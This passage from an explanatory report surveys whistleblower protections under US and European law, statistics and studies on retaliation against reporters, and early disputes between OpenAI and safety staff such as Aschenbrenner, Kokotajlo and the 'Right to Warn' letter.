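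The majority reasoned that a government must be able to supervise its employees' work, and that judges should not rule on every dispute over a memo. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens called it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before talking to their bosses. His objection applies strongly to statisticians, because producing correct figures is their official duty. Under *Garcetti*, a government analyst may have more constitutional protection for a letter to a newspaper than for an internal report of the same finding.

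Appeals courts disagree about whether to protect employees who refuse to falsify something. In *Jackler v. Byrne* (2011), a federal appeals court in New York protected a trainee police officer who had refused to replace a truthful report with a false one. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected that reasoning the same year, in a case about an official who refused to sign a statement his agency had drafted.

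The Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate statute for federal employees, can protect even a leak to the press if no statute or secrecy order prohibits it. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights. The agency fired him in 2006 for breaking its secrecy regulations. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that an agency's own regulation was not a "law" that could remove his protection. The Act would not have protected Frank Grevil's leak, because his reports were classified.

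### What the report was about

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. They only have to show that they reasonably believed one of these violations happened. The act does not protect an employee who warns that a product is dangerous unless they also reasonably believe that the company is committing such a violation.

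The aviation act covers reports of violations of any FAA order, regulation or standard, or of other federal law on air safety, which includes a false result in a certification file. California protects reports of a suspected violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, the opposite of the rule in *Garcetti*. In a 2023 case about a bartender's unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that a report is protected even if the person who received it already knew about the violation. That matters for technical staff, who often complain to the manager who approved the bad figure.

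None of these laws protects an employee merely for saying that a test was poorly designed. If no rule required a better test, the complaint is a professional disagreement, and an employer can usually dismiss someone over that.

### Who received the report

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who give information to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. It does not mention newspapers. In 2007, Boeing fired Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, who audited its computer controls, for talking to a Seattle newspaper. Their lawyers argued that the act covered them because it also protects employees who "cause information to be provided" to an agency, and officials read newspapers. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected the argument because it would have left the list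 of recipients with little purpose.

Other courts have given more protection to employees who talk to reporters. In 1982 a federal judge in Kansas held that the workplace-safety law protected a worker who had told a newspaper about unsafe conditions, because publicity can lead to an inspection. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, that law does not list exactly who must receive a report for it to be protected.

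#### Telling only the company

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave securities whistleblowers a second and stronger remedy. They can sue directly in federal court, have years rather than months to do so, and can recover double their lost pay. Paul Somers, a manager at the property company Digital Realty, tried to use this remedy. He had told senior management, but never the SEC, that his supervisor had removed controls that Sarbanes-Oxley required, and he said the company fired him for it.

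In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains that the act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and that the justices applied this definition to the ban on retaliation too. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts could not drop the "tell the SEC" condition, Courthouse News reported.

The US government had sided with Somers. One argument on his side was that auditors and lawyers often have to report inside the company first, so a ruling against him would leave them unprotected in the meantime. The court answered that they would be protected if they also told the SEC before the retaliation happened. That is a sound reading of the statute, but an internal reporter can't know when retaliation will come. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect purely internal reports, but it gives employees only 180 days to complain.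 Somers had not filed a complaint under it, and he sued seven months after the alleged retaliation.

#### The SEC programme

Dodd-Frank also created a programme that pays people for tips. If the SEC's case leads to penalties above $1 million, the whistleblowers share 10 to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). When the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the agency starts from 30% unless something counts against the claimant, such as taking part in the misconduct or delaying the report, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the wrongdoing. One whistleblower who had helped staff untangle a complicated fraud earned an award but received no payment, because the SEC had not collected any money.

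A person can send a tip anonymously, but needs a lawyer to submit it to qualify for an award. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* advises people to join the programme even if they don't want money, because it brings extra confidentiality protections. Those protections are limited, since the agency may use the information in its investigation and may have to hand over documents that identify a whistleblower in a court case. If only three engineers had access to a test file, its contents could identify the source even without a name.

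An employee who reports to the company first can date the tip from that day if the SEC receives it within 120 days. This rule helps the employee claim an award but does not protect against dismissal. An employee who is fired on day 30 and has not yet contacted the SEC is in the same position as Somers.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, which includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* still listed the rule in June 2026. The SEC first enforced it in 2015 against KBR, an engineering contractor that made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter outside the company without the legal department's approval.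 KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC had found no case in which it stopped anyone from communicating with the agency.

The ban also applies outside employment. The National Law Review describes a settlement with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their clients from reporting. But the ban protects only conversations with the SEC about securities violations, so an agreement that bars an engineer from talking to a journalist or an outside tester does not breach it.

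| Law | Whose staff | Subject | Protected recipients | Time to complain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud and SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who has told the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC | Usually six years |
| Aviation act | Airlines, aircraft makers, contractors | Air-safety rules | The employer or the federal government | 90 days |
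| Nuclear act | Licensed plants, Energy Department contractors | Nuclear-safety law | The employer, or officials in a proceeding | 180 days |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Nearly all employers in the state | Any law or regulation | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Usually three years |

The deadlines are short for someone who has just lost a job and may not know which law applies. The laws also differ on whether and when a worker can move a case to federal court. Sarbanes-Oxley, which Baig used, allows it after 180 days and includes the right to a jury. The nuclear act allows it after a year. The aviation act that John Barnett used did not allow it, which helps explain why his case was still before the department seven years after he filed.

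### What each side must prove

In most US employment cases that rest on indirect evidence, the employee presents some initial evidence of discrimination, the employer offers a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. This is difficult because the employer holds the records. Sarbanes-Oxley, the aviation act, the nuclear act and California's SB 53 instead use the contributing-factor standard, which puts the final burden of proof on the employer and requires clear and convincing evidence. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use this standard.

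#### Murray v. UBS

The leading case on the standard concerns Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the Swiss bank UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and expressed his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports to support their business strategies. The supervisor told him not to alienate the traders and to write what the business wanted. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint, despite a recent strong performance review.

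A jury awarded Murray $903,300 in 2017. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), holding that an employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a protected report, even without ill will. UBS had warned that innocent employers would lose cases. The justices replied that the second step protects them, since an employer wins by showing that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing.

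UBS then challenged another part of the jury instructions, in which the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three Second Circuit judges held that this was too broad, because the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of being sued before firing a whistleblower. The report has affected the process, but the company may have decided to fire the person for other reasons.

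The distinction is reasonable in principle, but applying it meant a retrial and wiped out both the award and another $1.77 million for Murray's legal costs (Insurance Journal, 2025), even though jurors had also found that UBS failed to prove it would have fired him anyway. Murray argued in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts use the definition the Second Circuit rejected. The Second Circuit judges had addressed this point in their opinion, saying that the courts he cited had not been deciding how to instruct a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 and dismissed the case in March, after the two sides settled (Law360, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*). Murray had first sued fourteen years earlier (Bloomberg Law, *UBS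 Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026).

Murray's jurors raised a problem common to many companies when they asked in a note whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision, or also those who contributed informally, including by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the report had, because of it, affected the decision. In its latest argument against Baig, Meta disputes the same link between knowledge and decision, saying that the managers he blames did not know about his protected reports.

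#### Lawson v. PPG

California added the contributing-factor standard to its Labor Code in 2003, but some courts kept using the older pretext test. Wallen Lawson, a salesman for the paint company PPG (not the Lawson of the 2014 Supreme Court case), said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in colours that customers had not ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He complained twice to an ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor sales. A federal judge rejected his whistleblower claim because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext.

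In 2022 the California Supreme Court held that a worker can win a retaliation case even if the employer's complaint about performance is genuine, so long as the worker's report also contributed to the employer's decision and the employer can't prove that it would have acted anyway.

### When the employer sues

A law against retaliation does not automatically protect an employee from a suit for theft of trade secrets, the claim Tesla brought against Martin Tripp. Congress addressed part of this problem in 2016 with section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code. Under that section, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person can also disclose the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality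 agreements, and those that don't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret act.

The section's wording limits its protection. The requirement that disclosure be "in confidence" excludes publication. The officials must be federal, state or local, which excludes foreign regulators and private testing organisations. Because of the word "solely", an employer could argue that the section doesn't protect someone who also had a grievance or hoped for an award. The section doesn't cover claims for breach of contract or authorise unlawful access to files.

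The immunity gives little help early in a case. Timothy Loftus, an executive at the insurer Unum, took documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss Unum's suit, because Loftus would have to support his immunity defence with evidence, and ordered him to hand over the documents.

Courts have not settled how far an employee may go in copying files. Sarbanes-Oxley protects "any lawful act", and employers argue that breaching a confidentiality policy is not a lawful act. In a 2008 discrimination case, a federal appeals court listed six things to weigh, including how the employee got the documents, who received them and whether there was another way to preserve the evidence. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, did better than Loftus. He copied files and gave information to federal regulators, and the bank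 countersued him over the files. In 2017 a judge allowed him to argue that public policy protected what he had done, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

Under these rulings, it seems safest to copy only what the report needs and give it only to a regulator or lawyer. But an employee who takes too little may be unable to prove its claims later, because the employer controls the originals.

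### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights protects whistleblowers under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers freedom of expression. Unlike the US courts, it has no fixed list of recipients to whom a disclosure must be made, and it can protect someone who went to the press. It weighs six factors: whether the person had another effective channel, whether the information was authentic, whether they acted in good faith, how much the public needed to know, how much harm the disclosure did, and how severe the punishment was.

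The court first set out these criteria in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of the press department at the prosecutor general's office, was dismissed for giving a newspaper letters that showed a senior politician putting pressure on prosecutors. The court ruled in his favour and Moldova reinstated him, but the office dismissed him again within weeks. He won a second judgment in 2018. Graciela Bevacqua also lost her job again after getting it back.

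Under the criterion of authenticity, people can lose protection even if they report in good faith. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor suspected from electronic records that a colleague was killing patients, and went to the prosecutor without checking the paper files, which showed that the suspicion was unfounded. The judges accepted that he had acted in good faith, but found no violation in his dismissal because he should have verified such a serious accusation first. Someone who reports a wrong test result would have the same duty to check the records available to them.

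*Halet v. Luxembourg* concerned how much weight to give the public interest in leaked documents. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, after a colleague's larger leak had shown how such companies cut their taxes in Luxembourg. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The court accepted that he met most of the criteria for protection, but thought the documents added too little to the earlier leak to justify the harm to PwC.

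In 2021 a panel of the Strasbourg court ruled against Raphaël Halet by five votes to two. In February 2023 the court's Grand Chamber, which rehears a few important cases, reversed the decision by twelve votes to five. It held that information need not be entirely new to matter, because a public debate can continue over years. It also found that the public interest in the documents outweighed the damage, including the harm to PwC's clients. Luxembourg had to pay Halet €15,000 in compensation and €40,000 towards his costs.

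The result was generous to Halet but offers less certainty than a statute would. Nobody can be sure in advance how judges will weigh the six criteria, and in his case two levels of court weighed the same facts differently. An employee also has to lose in the national courts first, as Georgiou did.

### One dismissal, three recipients

Suppose an engineer at an aircraft maker in California finds that the company has sent the FAA a passing result for a part that failed its test. She reports this to the FAA and attaches a dozen test files. Eight weeks later the company dismisses her for having emailed those files to her private account.

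The aviation act covers her employer, the subject of her report and its recipient. She must also have reasonably believed that the result was false, and the files should show that she did. She must then show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and that someone who influenced the decision knew about the report or suspected it. An eight-week gap is short enough to raise suspicion, but on the Second Circuit's reading, timing alone may not be enough. The court noted that federal employees have an easier rule, which lets them rely on evidence that the official knew of the report and acted soon afterward.

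Suppose the jury thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed to her dismissal, and 65% likely that the company would have dismissed anyone who emailed those files home. Both can be true, because the report may have sped up a dismissal that would have happened anyway. She passes the first step because 60% is more likely than not. The company's 65% would be enough under an ordinary standard of proof, but it needs clear and convincing evidence. Courts put no exact number on that standard but describe it as a high probability, so 65% probably falls short and she would win. If she had to prove that the report was the decisive reason, she would lose on the same evidence.

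Much would depend on how the company had treated other employees. If two colleagues had emailed test files home the year before and received only warnings, its defence would look weak, but if it had dismissed both, it might meet the higher standard. If the company found the emails in a search of her account that it ran only because of her report, she can also argue that the report led to the dismissal. Labor Department judges have often accepted that kind of argument, but some appeals courts want a closer link.

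The company could also sue her. The trade-secret immunity should cover the files she sent to the FAA in confidence. The copies in her private account are harder to defend, especially if she kept more than she reported.

If she had told only her manager, the aviation act and California's Labor Code would still protect her, and it would be easier to prove that the company knew. But the company could present the complaint as an ordinary technical disagreement, and no regulator would have a record of what she said or when. If the false result also misled investors, Sarbanes-Oxley could protect the internal complaint, though Dodd-Frank would not.

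If she had gone only to a newspaper, she would probably lose before a jury considered the emails. Neither the aviation act nor California's section lists the press, and *Tides v. Boeing* excludes it under Sarbanes-Oxley. The company could admit it fired her for talking to a reporter, and the trade-secret immunity would not apply.

In Europe the engineer could at least ask judges to weigh the public interest in the test result. They would ask why she had not gone to the aviation regulator. Halet had a good answer, because the tax arrangements he exposed were legal and no authority would have stopped them. The engineer would need to show that the regulator had ignored her, or that she had strong reason to think it would.

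## What counts, surveys and experiments show

The engineer with the failed aircraft part would have much of the law on her side, but few people who file complaints like hers win a ruling. OSHA handles retaliation complaints under 25 federal laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation and nuclear acts. Its records show how those complaints end, but not how many people suffer retaliation. Researchers have estimated this from collections of cases and from surveys, and their estimates range from about 6% to 82%.

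### Complaints to OSHA

In fiscal year 2023, OSHA closed 3,649 complaints and upheld 23 of them, or 0.6%. It dismissed 59%, and 24% ended in settlements. Employees withdrew 15% and moved 1% to federal court. As of May 2026, OSHA's statistics page had no data for later years.

Some laws produce only a handful of complaints a year, so the table adds up the agency's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

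| Law | Complaints closed | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| Aviation act | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Nuclear act | 159 | 1% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 1% | 24% | 57% | 16% | 2% |

The overall shares of whistleblower cases dismissed and upheld have hardly changed in two decades. Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws* reports that 58% were dismissed and 2% upheld from 2005 to 2014.

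The 1% understates how many complaints were sound, because employers with weak defences have good reason to settle before OSHA rules. About a quarter of employees got something when settlements are included, though the figures don't show how much.

A dismissal doesn't prove that nobody retaliated, either. OSHA has to reject late complaints and those the law doesn't cover, and it told Attaullah Baig that his warnings probably fell outside the law. The Labor Department's inspector general also found that about 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations in the year to October 2009 fell short on at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. That audit is too old to describe OSHA's work today, but it covers some of the dismissals in the 2005–2014 figures.

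In fiscal year 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and formally opened investigations into 3,352 of them, or 24%. If a quarter of those end well for the employee, only about 6% of the people who complained will get anything. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different years, and because many of the complaints OSHA turned away belonged with other agencies.

OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. In its 2027 budget request, the agency proposed to keep only the workplace-safety law and move the other 24 whistleblower laws it enforces to a new Office of Civil Rights. Engineers and analysts would mostly use one of those 24 laws.

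Federal employees have a separate agency, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). OSC (2025) reported nearly 400 favourable outcomes in retaliation and similar cases that year. Calculating a success rate would also require the total number of complaints.

### Tips to the SEC

The SEC counts tips and awards, which show whether information was useful to the agency, not what happened to the person at work. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two sent more than 14,000 of the 24,980 tips that Beri and Baker report for the year before. Without their tips, the total rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000.

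The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 whistleblowers in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but just over $60 million to 48 in 2025. The average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million. The agency turned down 275 people in 2025, so about one claimant in seven succeeded.

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* on Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy news site. By August, the same site was reporting that total payouts were slightly above those of 2025 but that the average award was at a record low (Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

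The SEC's awards in any year mostly go to people who sent their tips much earlier, and it can pay only where penalties exceed $1 million, so dividing 48 awards by 27,000 tips (0.2%) does not give a tip's chance of earning money.

### Collections of known cases

To estimate how often organisations punish people who speak up, researchers have to start from people who spoke up, whether or not they later complained, and the famous ones are the easiest to find.

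Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 to 67% of their 30 cases. Speaking up harmed careers in 43 to 57% and helped them in 17 to 30%. They give ranges because they could not always establish what had happened. For example, they were sure of retaliation in 17 cases and unsure in three, so the true count is between 17 and 20. They confirmed death threats in four cases, so the usual figure of 13% is a minimum, and the true share could be as high as 23%.

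These ranges allow for missing information but not for the chance involved in drawing 30 names at random from the lists. The usual statistical allowance for that chance widens the range for retaliation to roughly 39 to 81%. The sample also includes John Barnett and Walter Tamosaitis, so it does not independently confirm what their cases suggest.

In 2010 the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales published a study of who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that the company's own management or board had not brought to light, employees exposed about 17%, more than any other group, and auditors exposed about 10%.

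In 37% of the 27 cases that employees exposed, the employee hid their identity. Among those whose names came out, 82% (about 14 of 17) lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Some had also sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired them for speaking up or they had spoken up because they were fired.

The third collection consists of people who won. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep a share of the money recovered. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, identified 42 people behind 17 such cases that drug companies had settled, and interviewed 26 of them. Twenty-two had worked for the company they reported, and 18 of those said it had put pressure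 on them. That share, 82%, matches the earlier figure by coincidence. "Pressure" here included attempts to buy them off and colleagues refusing to speak to them, and only five of the 22 said they had lost their jobs as a result.

Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry after the settlement. Some of the others could afford to leave, since the median payment was $3 million after tax and lawyers' fees. But the cases took almost five years on average, and at least eight insiders described the financial consequences as devastating. One had lost two houses and his retirement savings. Thirteen of the 26 reported health problems from stress. None of the four outsiders reported anything similar, which suggests the harm came from depending on the company for a living.

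The interviewers point out that the people they spoke to probably did better than most, because the government had backed all their cases and every company had paid. The interviews also relied on people's memories of events from years earlier.

### Ordinary workplaces

Surveys of the general workforce find much less retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as summarised by the CFA Institute, 45% of US workers said they had seen wrongdoing. Of those, 65% reported it, and 22% of those who did said they had suffered retaliation. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites earlier research that found retaliation rates between 6 and 38%.

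In the same survey, 46% of people who had kept quiet about wrongdoing gave fear of retaliation as a reason. At these rates, 450 people in a workforce of 1,000 would see wrongdoing and about 290 would report it, of whom about 64 would suffer retaliation. Of the 160 or so who would say nothing, about 72 would give fear of retaliation as a reason, slightly more than the number who would suffer it.

The survey is old, and its results depend on what workers consider wrongdoing and retaliation. It counts a worker who tells a supervisor about a colleague's false expenses the same as one who accuses the chief executive of fraud.

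### How publicity changes the rate

Press coverage could explain much of the gap between 22% and 62%, the midpoint of Beri and Baker's range. A reporter is more likely to write about an engineer whom a company fired and sued than about one whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem.

Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 140 of them (14%) suffer retaliation. If one in ten of those 140 cases becomes public, but only one in a hundred of the other 860, the public would hear about 14 cases with retaliation and about nine without. A researcher who collected every public case would then find a retaliation rate of 62%.

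In general, if *r* is the true rate and a case is *k* times as likely to become public when there was retaliation, the rate among public cases is

*p* = *kr* / (*kr* + 1 − *r*)

and solving for the true rate gives

*r* = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

The factor of ten is only an illustration, and none of these studies measures the real one. The answer depends heavily on it:

| How many times as likely to become public | True rate if 57% observed | True rate if 62% observed | True rate if 67% observed | True rate if 82% observed |
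| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no effect) | 57% | 62% | 67% | 82% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 21% | 25% | 29% | 48% |
| 10 | 12% | 14% | 17% | 31% |
| 20 | 6% | 8% | 9% | 19% |

By the same formula, the survey's 22% and the famous cases' 62% can both be right only if retaliation makes a case about six times as likely to become public, which seems plausible. The factor would have to be 26 at the older studies' lowest rate, 6%, and about 3 at their highest, 38%.

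But neither 14% nor 22% can be taken as the risk facing a particular person. Cases also become famous because the wrongdoing was serious, and organisations probably fight harder when they have more to lose. If so, famous cases exaggerate the risk of reporting a colleague's false expense claims but may be a fair guide to the risk of telling a regulator that the company's main product doesn't work.

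Another kind of selection pushes the figures down. Dyck, Morse and Zingales point out that people who expect the worst consequences tend not to speak up. If the employees with the harshest bosses stay silent, every rate here, including the survey's, is lower than it would be if everyone who saw wrongdoing reported it.

### Protection and false reports

Researchers can't observe undetected wrongdoing in real companies, but they can see every choice in a laboratory. Mechtenberg and colleagues had 600 people, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, play a game for money over 30 rounds. In each round, an employer decided whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer 50 points and harmed a bystander. An employee then chose whether to report the employer. A prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee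 unless the employee had protection.

The researchers made half the employees unproductive, so that an employer would want to dismiss them whether or not they reported anything. If reporting protects them from dismissal, these employees have a reason to report an innocent employer. Critics of whistleblower laws often worry that workers who expect to lose their jobs will make such false reports.

The prosecutors' payoffs gave them less reason to investigate when false reports were common. They lost 10 points for investigating a guilty employer and 20 for ignoring one, while they lost 20 for investigating an innocent employer and nothing for ignoring one. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only if the employer is more than two-thirds likely to be guilty. Suppose 50 employers out of 100 break the rule and all their employees report them. If the unproductive half of the other 50 employees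 also file reports, there are 50 true reports and 25 false ones, so a reported employer is exactly two-thirds likely to be guilty and the prosecutor gains nothing by investigating. If only 40 employers are guilty and employees follow the same reporting pattern, a prosecutor should ignore the reports.

The players behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. When any report brought protection, employees reported more real misbehaviour, but they also made false reports, and prosecutors responded to reports less often than when there was no protection. Employers did not misbehave any less. When only reports confirmed by an investigation brought protection, employees made far fewer false reports and employers misbehaved less often.

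Real laws don't limit protection to people who turn out to be right, mainly because investigations can miss the truth. The game is weak support for such a limit because, in its main version, an investigation always found the truth. Federal inspectors at Theranos did not catch anyone deleting readings, although former staff had seen it happen, and a law that required confirmation might have left Erika Cheung unprotected on that point. The game's reports were also a single yes or no with no evidence attached, whereas an engineer can send test files that help an investigator tell a sound report from a self-serving one.

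False reports can also do harm if investigators believe them. Beri and Baker summarise an argument by the economist Yehonatan Givati that compliance depends on how often false reports succeed, not on how many people file. If a company faces a 50% chance of a $100 million fine for cheating, cheating costs it $50 million on average. If false reports give an honest company a 20% chance of the same fine, honesty saves only $30 million on average, so a company that stands to gain $40 million from cheating will cheat.

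### Rewards and public opinion

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes an experiment on whether money makes people report wrongdoing. Players formed three-person firms in which the manager could break a rule, benefiting the firm's employees but harming six other players representing the public. An employee who reported the manager lost money in some sessions and gained money in others. In some sessions, members of the public could send the employee a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew about the harm.

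Butler and colleagues found that rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did little to weaken people's other motives, although economists had worried that payment would turn a moral act into a commercial one. The prospect of public judgement increased reporting when the public knew about the harm and reduced it when the public didn't. Someone who exposes a doctored statistic or a discarded reading may be closer to the second situation, because outsiders can't easily see who was harmed.

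Evidence from real frauds also suggests that rewards encourage reporting. Butler and colleagues, citing the 2010 fraud study, note that employees exposed 41% of frauds in sectors where the False Claims Act offers a reward and 14% elsewhere. Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that heavier regulation didn't explain the difference. They also found a smaller share of frivolous suits in health care, where the rewards apply, than in other industries. This is some reason to doubt that rewards flood the authorities with bad claims, but it doesn't test the Hamburg result, which concerned job protection.

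By contrast, all 26 drug-company insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed said the reward had not motivated them, and only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. The others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had sued because family or friends encouraged them to. They may not have wanted to admit to an interviewer that they acted for the money. Or they may have been telling the truth and the reward still mattered, because it paid the lawyers who handled their cases.

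Beri and Baker also found moral motives more often than financial ones, in at least 87% of their cases compared with 27%. They note that laboratory studies have had conflicting results on whether rewards crowd out moral motives, so the result from Butler's team does not settle the question.

In Givati's theoretical model, the best reward for a whistleblower rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose. The reward should also stay below the fine, since otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, report it and split the profit.

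These conditions are hard to meet for well-paid staff. As an invented example, suppose an engineer expects to lose $2 million in future earnings by reporting, thinks she has a 10% chance of an award and would receive 20% of the penalty. She breaks even only if the penalty reaches $100 million, or $500 million if the chance is 2%. A reward that depends on a large fine may therefore do little for someone who reports a breach of a safety rule that carries a small fine.

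### Staying anonymous

Most of the people in these studies, including 18 of the 22 drug-company insiders, began by telling someone at work. Half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers reported internally first, although at least 83% eventually went outside. Starting inside gives the organisation a chance to fix the problem, but managers then know whom to suspect later. Courts keep False Claims Act suits secret at first, yet Kesselheim and colleagues found that earlier internal complaints had made some of their interviewees obvious suspects.

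Of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it, though four cases are too few to give a rate. Secrecy can be hard to keep even when an authority never reveals a name. In a model by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, described by Mechtenberg and colleagues, an authority that responds too reliably to reports gives the reporter away, because the company can infer from an inspection that someone talked. The authority can protect its sources better by sometimes ignoring a report, but this lets some wrongdoing go.

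## Disputes inside AI companies over safety tests and reports

Nearly all the public disputes between AI companies and their safety staff have happened at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Reporters follow OpenAI more closely than other AI companies, so this is weak evidence that its rivals treat their staff better. The record begins in April 2024 and consists mostly of accusations and denials, because no court appears to have ruled on any of the OpenAI dismissals.

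### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the "superalignment" team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

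Two months later, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material. He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its methods, and had shared it with board members. He said the company told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just giving him a warning. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

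If his account is right, the company came close to admitting that the memo was a contributing factor. That would help him in court only if the memo was a protected disclosure, and a warning that a company guards its secrets badly does not necessarily report a breach of any law. He does not appear to have sued.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, also left that April. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

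OpenAI gave the same agreement to everyone who left, before anyone had disclosed anything, so it did not have to find out who its critics were. People who signed could not explain their silence, because the terms also required silence about the agreement itself.

The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. According to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, OpenAI said it would release past employees from the agreements. In August, Altman wrote that the company had voided both the non-disparagement terms and the clause that let it cancel shares.

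OpenAI conceded more here than in any of the later disputes. Reporters had the contracts, which hundreds of people had received, so the company could not blame the dispute on one employee's misunderstanding or misconduct. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for the change but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

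On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws deal with illegal acts and few laws then covered the risks that worried them.

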